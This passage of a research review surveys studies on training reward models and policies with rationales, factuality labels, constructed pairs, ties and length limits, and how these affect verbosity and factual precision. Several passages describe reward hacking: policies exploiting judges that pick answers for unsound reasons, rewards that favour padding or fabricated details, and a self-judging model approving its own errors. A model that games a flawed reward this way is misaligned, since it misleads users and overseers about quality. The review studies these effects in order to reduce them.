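Rationales can also be used to train the reward model instead of the policy. A rationale could identify which feature of the winning answer mattered. Reward models and judges trained with rationales usually pick the better answer more often than those trained without them, especially when the rationales are sound. There is much less evidence about how this training affects verbosity and unsupported claims. Most of the studies report only accuracy or win rates, and their main results don't count unsupported claims.

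### Tying the reward to the stated reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every training example, a reward model can fit the preferences perfectly by rewarding red, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. In chat data, length can mislead a reward model in the same way.

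Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". It has four steps:

1. A trainable encoder turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ · θ.
2. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason, φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ, and the remainder, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.
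3. Multiplying each part by θ gives two rewards, r_reason and r_rest, which add up to the total.
4. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. It also penalises the squared difference in r_rest between the two recordings.

Suppose r_reason scores the larger cube 0.8 higher for its size, and r_rest scores the red cube 1.2 higher for its colour. A large red cube then scores 2.0 higher than a small blue one, but a large blue cube scores 0.4 lower than a small red one. The penalty on the colour difference is 1.2², or 1.44. If training removes that difference, the large blue cube scores 0.8 higher than the small red one.

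A relaxed version of step 4 lets r_rest differ, as long as r_reason favours the preferred recording more strongly. Both versions also limit r_reason's share of the total reward.

If size and colour always went together, the encoder could still satisfy the loss by placing colour along the reason's direction. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks with the same reason. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so colour alone couldn't explain all the preferences.

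### Accuracy when the misleading feature changes

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct recording after the researchers swapped the colours. The models in the first two columns received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, and those in the last two received camera images. With the original colours, every model was right at least 83% of the time.

| Training | Pick, numbers | Place, numbers | Pick, images | Push, images |
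| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Verdicts, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reasons as an extra loss | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe, relaxed | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

The image models trained without reasons chose the wrong cube in five out of six picking pairs. Adding the reason as an extra loss helped much less than the strict version of ReCouPLe. When the researchers removed the penalty on r_rest, average accuracy on the first two tests fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% from training on verdicts alone. Most of the gain therefore came from ruling out other features, which rationale-DPO doesn't do. But ReCouPLe didn't always help. When trained on four tasks, the strict version scored 86.0% on pulling a cube, compared with 90.7% for training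 on verdicts alone.

Training with reasons for only 25% of the pairs worked nearly as well as training with reasons for all of them. The strict version still scored 78.3% on picking and 94.0% on placing. This is encouraging because reasons cost more to collect than verdicts. But every reason in this test was the same sentence, so 250 copies per task may have been enough. Human raters would give different reasons for different pairs.

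Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe only on simulated robots. A program generated the reasons from the known reward, whereas human raters may give unreliable ones. In chat, a rater might write only that an answer "covers more of her career". The strict version of ReCouPLe would then discourage the reward model from using any other difference between the answers, including accuracy.

### Right verdicts on unsound grounds

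Some judge models write a reason before choosing between two answers. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct verdicts, but a judge can choose correctly for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses bullet points.

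One study measured how often judge models reach correct verdicts for reasons that differ from people's. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people commented on the answers they compared. Gemini 3 Pro combined three people's judgements of each pair into a reference reason, then checked whether the judge's reason named the same decisive factors. Among correct verdicts, the reasons failed this check 59.0% of the time for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, although the two judges were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1%.

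Some of the reasons that failed the check may have been sound, because people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was only 5.6%, perhaps partly because it wrote the references. But its checks largely agreed with those of human annotators in a sample of 53 cases.

The difference in the judges' reasons seems to affect the policies trained against them. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

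The proposed remedy, R-Align, gives a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and its reason matches the reference. The comparison judges received a reward of 1 for any correct verdict. The last column of the table gives the average score over eight benchmarks for policies trained against each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Judge and training | Correct verdicts | Unsound reasons among them | Policy's average score |
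| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, none | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, none | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Rewarding only verdicts made the larger judge's verdicts more accurate but its reasons worse. Rewarding the reasons as well improved both, and the policies scored about two points higher than with verdicts alone. The gains were clearest on open-ended chat. With the smaller judge, the policy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

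These experiments can't show whether sounder reasons restrain length growth, because every policy run automatically gave the lowest reward to any answer that exceeded the length of a reference answer by more than a set limit. The limit was 60% for short references and 40% for long ones. The benchmarks also didn't measure factual precision.

### Critiques before scores

Other reward models write a critique of a single answer, then take that critique into account when scoring the answer. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained Llama 3 models to do this. Each model first learned to imitate critiques from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then wrote its own critiques of the training answers and learned to score the answers using those critiques.

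Reward models trained with rationales were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary reward models, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. When the reward models picked the best of 16 answers, win rates rose by less, 1.84 and 0.89 points.

Learning to score from their own critiques was important to the models' accuracy. When Ankner and colleagues used the larger model's critiques instead, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 5.60 points, to about a point below that of an ordinary reward model. The larger model's critiques may have been better, but they weren't available when the reward model was in use.

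*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) found that the quality of the critiques also mattered. A reward model built on LLaMA-7B got 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and only 43.1% with critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat. A stronger reward model, with 35 billion parameters, improved slightly even with the Llama 2 critiques, from 71.8% to 73.9%.

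In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated critiques without a stronger teacher model. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a preference pair only if the chosen answer's average score was higher than the rejected one's, then had the model summarise or rank the remaining critiques. RewardBench accuracy was 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranking, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. Accuracy fell when they did not filter the pairs.

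The filter checks only whether the critiques agree with the verdict, and Lai and colleagues showed that a critique can do so and still give unsound reasons. However, some evidence suggests that these critiques were often sound. Yu and colleagues report a score of about 88 on CriticBench, which tests whether a model can recognise flawed solutions to reasoning problems, up from 81 for the original Llama model. This is the closest any of these critique-writing studies comes to measuring factuality, but the benchmark covers problems in areas such as mathematics and code, not the claims in a long answer.

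None of the three studies reports an effect on verbosity bias. Critiques could even strengthen this bias if they mostly point out omissions. In an illustration by Ankner and colleagues, the critique describes a short answer as correct but faults it for not mentioning another method.

### Reasons written by people

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include written justifications from human raters, so a model doesn't have to guess why an answer won. Researchers don't always use these justifications. Yu and colleagues, for example, took only the ratings from HelpSteer2 and had their model write the critiques.

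Imitating human comments has had mixed results. *MM-RLHF* (2025) trained reward models for systems that handle both images and text. It found no significant improvement from using raters' concise comments directly as training targets, so it used expanded versions. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two judges to imitate HelpSteer3 comments. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for one judge but fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the other.

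*EnGRICH* uses the comments to check a judge's reasoning instead. One model learns from 12,000 commented pairs to list the key points that a sound critique should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The critique's score is:

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. The score counts only if the judge's verdict is correct. The key-point model also writes lists for another 48,000 pairs that have verdicts but no comments.

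With this training, the two judges averaged 69.2% and 70.3% accuracy, about three points higher than when only their verdicts were rewarded. An earlier method, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scores a judge's critique by its overlap with human critiques. In Li and colleagues' comparison, that method did about as well as rewarding verdicts alone, so the benefit of human comments seems to depend heavily on how training uses them.

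Li and colleagues also trained policies against the larger judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 39.6% before training, 40.5% with a judge rewarded only for verdicts, and 42.8% with *EnGRICH*. Because this metric adjusts for length, the improvement is unlikely to come only from longer answers. But it doesn't show whether answers grew longer, and the policy tests didn't measure factual precision.

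### Finding the real reason

A plausible explanation of a preference can still be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tested explanations of reward models' preferences by editing the answers. For example, if the explanation is that a reward model favors step-by-step answers, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing steps from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

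For one reward model, only 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. A small model trained on the results of such tests reached 48.4%. Some explanations may have failed because the edits changed something else or were too slight. Still, the low rates are a reason to distrust rationales that a model writes after seeing the verdict, such as those Mistral wrote for rationale-DPO.

The explanations also helped He and colleagues find biases. In 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, they identified six suspect preferences, including "verbosity padding", or restating the same content at greater length. They then rewrote rejected answers to include these features and retrained the reward model to still prefer the chosen answers. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference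 data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. They don't report a separate result for padding.

These studies suggest that a rationale helps only if it states the real reason for the preference. ReCouPLe took its reasons from the known reward, and R-Align improved judges by rejecting reasons that missed the decisive factor. Shuffled and reversed rationales did harm in Just and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with this. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Yu and colleagues improved accuracy without checking each critique's reasoning against the raters' reasons.

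A reward model can learn to favour the wrong quality even when raters give their true reasons. Suppose the rater in the Curie example chose the longer answer because it looked thorough, and gave that as the reason. A method like ReCouPLe would then tie the reward more closely to looking thorough, and the invented patent would still count in the answer's favour. To reduce unsupported claims, the rater would also have to check the facts and prefer the accurate answer.

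## Training experiments with other added labels and pairs

Besides adding rationales to preference data, researchers can label answers or single statements as true or false, construct pairs in which surface features don't determine which answer is preferred, or state a length limit in the prompt. Training with factuality labels usually raises factual precision, but some models achieve this largely by making fewer claims. Training with length limits makes models write shorter answers when asked to, but not by default. The evidence on constructed pairs comes mainly from reward models and artificial tasks.

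### Marking whole answers as true or false

Asked for the capital of Australia, a rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, repairs such pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or false, and if only the chosen answer is false, the two answers swap places. Training then minimises:

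L = − average of log σ( Δ − βλh )

Δ is the difference in implicit rewards from ordinary DPO. h is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one false, and 0 if both have the same label. The researchers set λ to 100. With that value and β = 0.1, the weight of a pair with h = 1 starts close to 1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pair, and stays there until Δ approaches 10. By then, training would have multiplied the odds of the factual answer over the false one by nearly e^100.

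The researchers built 45,000 pairs from an existing preference collection. They created extra false answers by having a language model insert two or three errors into correct ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
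| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the error rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO beat DPO in all seven and beat the starting model in six.

F-DPO changes both the data and the loss, and the researchers tested the two changes separately on five of the models. The average error rate was 20.0% with ordinary DPO, 16.3% with swapping alone, 13.1% with the new loss alone and 7.9% with both. But the new loss also filters the data. Without swapping, a pair whose chosen answer is the false one has h = −1, and the formula gives it a weight of almost zero, which has nearly the same effect as deleting it. This makes it hard to tell whether the gain comes from the data or the algorithm.

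The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also graded the answers, although its grades correlated at 0.8 with human ones in a sample. It also gave refusals high marks for factuality. In one printed example, the DPO policy complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption and got 1 out of 10, while the F-DPO policy declined and got 9. On AlpacaEval prompts, the largest improvement over a starting model was from 11.0% to 9.0%. Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the researchers' own prompts, got worse on AlpacaEval, from 1.7% to 3.0%.

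The researchers describe F-DPO's answers as more cautious and concise but don't report their lengths. Swapping the Canberra pair makes the shorter answer the preferred one, so models trained on pairs like it learn brevity as well as accuracy. The helpfulness grades GPT-4o-mini gave on the held-out prompts also rose for all seven models, so the policies can't simply have stopped answering.

### Labelling sentences and statements

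A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, so one label for the whole answer is crude. In the Curie pair, a fact-checker would choose the shorter answer, and ordinary DPO would then lower the probability of everything in the longer one, including the true statement that she discovered polonium.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions. An annotator model labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect. For each question, the answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer. Mask-DPO then computes Δ from only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and only the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. If each fact about Curie had its own sentence, training would lower the probability of the sentences about the third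 daughter, the patent and the French Academy, but would not target the sentence about polonium.

FactAlign, from Huang and Chen, builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. FactAlign applies the KTO loss to whole answers and, with double weight, to each sentence. GPT-3.5 checks the claims against Wikipedia passages. A sentence is marked good only if all its claims are supported, and an answer is marked good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. At 80% precision, an answer needs at least 71 supported claims to pass, so the answer labels reward quantity as well as accuracy.

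*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a reinforcement learning method called RLFH. The policy writes an answer, splits it into statements and checks each one against Wikipedia passages. If an answer wrongly says that Alan Turing was born in 1911 and was American, PPO penalises each error at the point where it occurs. A separate reward for informative statements discourages refusals and very short answers.

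All three groups found that finer labels worked better than one label per answer. When Gu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on the same annotations, 68.4% of its sentences were correct, compared with 77.5% for Mask-DPO. After one round of training, FactAlign's precision was 78.4% with the sentence loss and 73.3% without it. For Llama 3.1 8B, RLFH's average precision over three test sets was 68.6% with a reward for each statement and 64.7% with one reward for the whole answer.

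### More accurate, or more cautious?

Each group also tested its models on biographies. The table shows the average number of claims per biography before and after training. The counts for FactAlign are approximate, calculated from its total number of claims and its precision.

| Method and model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask-DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 30.3% → 39.4% |
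| FactAlign, Gemma 2B | 15.6 → 30.9 | 11.8 → 20.8 | 57.0% → 59.8% |
| FactAlign, Llama 3 8B | 27.8 → 35.0 | 22.8 → 20.7 | 55.0% → 62.8% |
| RLFH, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 48.7% → 55.8% |
| RLFH, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 46.7% → 52.3% |

Precision rose in every row, but for different reasons. Mask-DPO cut the total number of claims by 43%. If the share of unsupported claims had stayed the same, their number would still have fallen from 31.6 to 17.9, so about five sixths of the reduction in unsupported claims came from making fewer claims overall. After training with FactAlign, Gemma 2B made almost twice as many supported claims, but also many more unsupported ones. Only Llama 3 8B, trained with FactAlign, made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones.

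This pattern fits what the labels reward. Mask-DPO ranks answers by their share of correct sentences, which a model can raise by leaving things out, whereas FactAlign also rewards the number of claims. Leaving things out can make an answer less informative. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the trained model was asked what a hei-tiki (a Māori neck pendant) is and wrote that its purpose is not well documented, although the reference text describes it as a fertility symbol.

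RLFH reduced the share of biography prompts that Qwen answered from 73% to 59%. The results for Llama on HotpotQA, the question set used in training, are better evidence of improved accuracy. Correct claims per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2, wrong ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1, and the model still answered practically every question.

The measured gain also depends on the checker. On 177 questions similar to those in training, as scored by the annotator that had labelled Mask-DPO's training data, correct sentences rose from 461 to 548 and incorrect ones fell from 476 to 161. By FActScore, which was not used in training, supported claims stayed at about six per answer and unsupported claims fell only from 21.3 to 18.6. The policy may partly have learned to write sentences that the annotator labels correct, whether or not they are.

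### Pairs that isolate a surface feature

Other researchers construct pairs so that length, formatting or similar features poorly predict which answer is chosen. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses counterfactual pairs that target particular biases of preference models. For verbosity, a pair might contain the short Curie answer, marked as chosen, and the same answer padded with pleasantries, marked as rejected. The paper targets specific features because earlier work had found that generic counterfactuals can lack variety and have little effect.

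*RRM* (2024) more broadly targets features that help an answer win regardless of the prompt. It adds pairs in which such features don't predict the winner, including neutral pairs in which neither answer should win, such as two recipes of different lengths given in response to a question about Marie Curie. The researchers report more accurate reward models and better policies. Singhal and colleagues applied a similar principle by adding pairs with mismatched answers.

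These methods weaken the influence of irrelevant features. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts them with methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones, such as Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Crome generates pairs of answers that differ in a quality that should matter. For example, a pair could be a correct biography of Curie and a copy with the wrong birth year. Both have the same length, so only accuracy distinguishes them. F-DPO's deliberately corrupted answers serve much the same purpose.

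All these methods require someone to decide which features matter, or at least which ones don't. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead search for answers that a particular reward model scores wrongly. They start from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. To find a good answer with a low score, they build one token by token, each time choosing from a well-trained policy's most likely next tokens one that lowers the reward. If the finished answer scores below the pair's rejected answer, they add the two to the training data, with the new answer as the preferred one.

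Reward models retrained this way were on average less affected by padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings than ordinary reward models or those trained with RRM. But the experiments used safety datasets, and the padding diluted harmful content, so the results don't directly measure a preference for long answers. The method also assumes that an answer remains good after a search designed to make it score badly.

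### Ties between equally good answers

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If m is the difference between their implicit rewards, the loss for a tie is:

L_tie = − ½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

This loss is lowest when the policy is indifferent (m = 0). The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0.10 when m = 0.2 and 0.76 when m = 2, so a tie on which the policy is already indifferent does not change the policy. Moya and colleagues first train a policy with ordinary DPO, compute m for every candidate tie, and train again with the ties whose m is furthest from zero.

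According to the theory behind the method, a policy can come to rely on an irrelevant feature because the feature predicts the winner directly, or because it tends to occur with a relevant one. Collecting more ordinary pairs doesn't help, because pairs from the same source preserve both patterns. Balancing the data by length may have had so little effect on RLCD because length could still vary with quality.

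In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine the better hotel, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with it. Each tie paired the better hotel's profile with a copy in which those seven details came from another hotel. The test used hotels for which this correlation was reversed. Trained with 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

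Neither task involved length or factual claims. Good ties are harder to make when the two answers differ in length. A padded copy of an answer wastes the reader's time, so treating it as a tie with the original would teach the policy to ignore a real fault, while a copy lengthened with new facts may be better than the original. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that using the method on natural preference data will require edits that preserve quality.

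### Length limits in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* makes the desired length explicit by adding a word limit to the prompt. It uses each pair whose answers differ by at least ten words to make two new pairs. In one, both answers fit within the limit and the original preference is kept. In the other, the limit falls between the two lengths and the shorter answer is preferred.

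The short Curie answer has 27 words and the long one has around 60. A 40-word limit makes the short answer win, but with a 70-word limit the long one still wins, even though it includes an invented patent.

The researchers changed only the data, training with ordinary DPO on 3,200 original pairs and 5,954 new ones. They tested Llama 2 70B on prompts with length limits. Its answers exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time after ordinary DPO on the original data, 45.0% after length-regularised DPO at its stronger setting, and 7.1% after training with the new pairs added. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, answers were almost always too long after ordinary DPO on the original data, but less than 10% of the time with the new pairs. Length-regularised DPO makes answers shorter in general, but it doesn't teach the model to meet a specific length limit.

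The advantage disappears when the user states no limit. The table gives average lengths in words on the ordinary AlpacaEval prompts.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length-limit pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 211 | 220 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 218 | 242 |
| Llama 3 8B | 188 | 158 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 308 | 285 |

Two models became wordier and two became briefer. The study didn't measure factual precision. A length limit would probably reduce the number of unsupported claims, since GPT-4o made fewer errors when asked for shorter answers, but the policy wouldn't learn from these pairs to cut false claims before true ones.

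### Who supplies the labels, and how their errors spread

| Method | Source of the added labels | Change to the training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-DPO | GPT-4o-mini | Larger margin for factual answers |
| Mask-DPO | Annotator model | Leaves out some sentences |
| FactAlign | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | Adds a term for each sentence |
| RLFH | The policy itself, with Wikipedia | PPO with a reward for each statement |
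| Selective ties | A rule for editing irrelevant features | None |
| Length limits | A word count | None |

Factuality labels cost far more than word counts, which are nearly free and almost never wrong. Gu and colleagues' annotator had to label about 257,000 answers to produce at most 8,046 pairs. At Min and colleagues' estimate of $4 per biography for human checking, labelling that many answers would have cost about $1 million, so a model has to do the labelling.

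A wrong label does the most damage in F-DPO. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 10% of answers at random, 18% of the pairs in which both answers are factual would get two different labels. F-DPO would give these pairs nearly the maximum weight for a difference that doesn't exist, and in half of them it would also swap the preferred and rejected answers. Such mistakes are likely, because GPT-4o-mini was prompted to count vague or incomplete answers as false. In Mask-DPO, a wrong label mostly affects one sentence. FactAlign counts a true claim as unsupported if its Wikipedia search finds nothing about it, which could teach a model to avoid obscure facts.

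In RLFH, the choice of judge can affect how much the policy writes. The trained Llama model made 2.5 correct claims per HotpotQA answer when DeepSeek-V2-Lite judged its statements and 6.2 when it judged its own, with almost the same precision. Self-judging removes the need for another model, but Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model could approve its own errors in ways that people would struggle to detect.

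Even when the labels are accurate, preference training can make a model less accurate if the chosen answers contain facts it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues gave Llama a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the share of its sentences that were correct from 49.2% to 39.4%. The pilot study in *FLAME* had found the same effect with biographies.

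## Comparisons of data changes with algorithm changes, and how to tell whether a fix worked

Few studies change both the data and the algorithm in the same set-up. In the best example, better data raised general quality more than a different algorithm did. However, neither algorithm was a remedy for verbosity, and the tests of truthfulness were narrow. It is also hard to tell whether a remedy has worked, because shortening answers can do harm that the usual tests miss.

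### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues started every run in their main comparison from the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, then compared DPO with PPO on five of them, using the same labelled pairs for both. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks and the score on TruthfulQA. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8 on average and 56.6 on TruthfulQA.

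| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

With DPO, the best of these datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points, while switching to PPO added at most 1.2. The choice of data mattered even more on TruthfulQA, where PPO did worse than DPO on four of the five datasets. Part of the 6.3-point gap comes from one unusual dataset, the Arena votes. Training on it cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and without it the gap is 4.3 points.

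This supports the view that data matter more than algorithms, but only for the datasets and algorithms the researchers tried. Adding a worse dataset would widen the range of results across datasets, and a study of length corrections would need different algorithms.

One comparison comes closer to testing richer labels. Choosing UltraFeedback's pairs by the average of GPT-4's separate scores instead of its overall score raised the benchmark average from 60.3 to 61.0 and TruthfulQA from 67.6 to 69.3. The TruthfulQA gain is about 14 of 817 questions, so it could be due to chance.

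Ivison and colleagues measured "factuality" as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and no dataset changed that accuracy by as much as one point. For TruthfulQA, they used trained classifiers to judge whether written answers were both true and informative. Their main results include a length-controlled win rate, but not answer lengths or counts of unsupported claims.

### Which part of the data matters

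Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen answers. In their experiments, better chosen answers improved performance whether the rejected answers were good or bad. A larger gap between the two helped mainly because it usually came with a better chosen answer. Their intuition is that one can't reasonably expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. The abstract describes the gains as general performance and doesn't mention length or factuality.

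Ivison and colleagues, however, found no advantage in using answers from stronger models. They built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, each using only answers from the strongest, middle or weakest group of models. Training on these sets gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Making the chosen answer better can even increase unsupported claims, as the retrieved biographies did in the pilot study for *FLAME*.

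*When Data is the Algorithm* keeps the algorithm fixed and filters the data. The researchers labelled every pair in five public DPO datasets by task and prompt quality, and used a reward model to check that the chosen answer was the better one. They then combined the best pairs into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and beats it on key benchmarks. The abstract again mentions no measure of length or factuality. Such a filter could preserve verbosity bias, because a reward model that favours long answers would tend to reject pairs in which the concise answer was rightly chosen.

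### Pairs from a single pair of models

A cheap way to make preference data, known as delta learning, needs no judge. A large model and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, and the large model's answer always counts as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any difference in the two models' habits then helps predict the label. Suppose the large model uses a feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction p_c of its answers and the small model in a fraction p_r. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, picks the chosen answer with accuracy:

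accuracy = ½ + ½ · | p_c − p_r |

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of answers and the small one in 30%, a rule that favours bullet points is right 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this accuracy. Overall averages can also hide the difference between the models. If the rates are 90% and 10% on mathematics but 10% and 90% on coding, the two models use bullet points equally often across an even mix of the two, yet a policy that distinguishes the subjects can predict the label 90% of the time.

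Length was one such feature. When Gemma 2 27B wrote the chosen answers and Gemma 2 9B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 87% of pairs, with a median difference of 723 characters. In the original dataset, where a judge ranked answers from many models, the figures were 55% and 64 characters. In pairs from the 7B and 1B versions of OLMo 2, length did almost nothing to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, but training on single-pair OLMo 2 data still gave poor results. Other formatting features distinguished chosen from rejected answers to mathematics questions well for one OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and perfectly for another pair of models.

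Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the datasets to measure their effect. The original dataset raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points and its TruthfulQA score by 4.5. The single-pair datasets lowered the average by 0.1 and raised TruthfulQA by 0.3. All these runs used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, so correcting for length in the loss was not enough to make the single-pair datasets improve the average.

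The original data use answers from more models than the single-pair data, and they also use a judge. To separate these two effects, the researchers drew answers from nine models without a judge. This improved the average for three of the four policies they trained, but by much less than the judged data did, which suggests that the judge matters too. The length figures describe the training pairs, not the trained policies' answers, and TruthfulQA was the only test of truthfulness.

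### A length penalty with side effects

The OLMo 2 pairs show that a misleading signal can remain when length is not the problem. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing a reward for length can make a policy rely more on other features, an effect they call "reward bias substitution".

In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. A Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted a length penalty:

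reward = Skywork score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for 12 runs of 600 steps each. They then tested each policy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. A model judge compared the answers with the references, so answers didn't lose points for extra words, as they can under exact match.

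| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with training without a penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty did not cause this damage, so the penalty did.

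Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and that reward models already favour confident answers, as Fein and colleagues found. An outside audit they cite found that the same Skywork model also rewards fabricated quotations and invented supporting details. A policy could therefore write less and still invent more, and a trivia test with one-fact answers wouldn't detect that.

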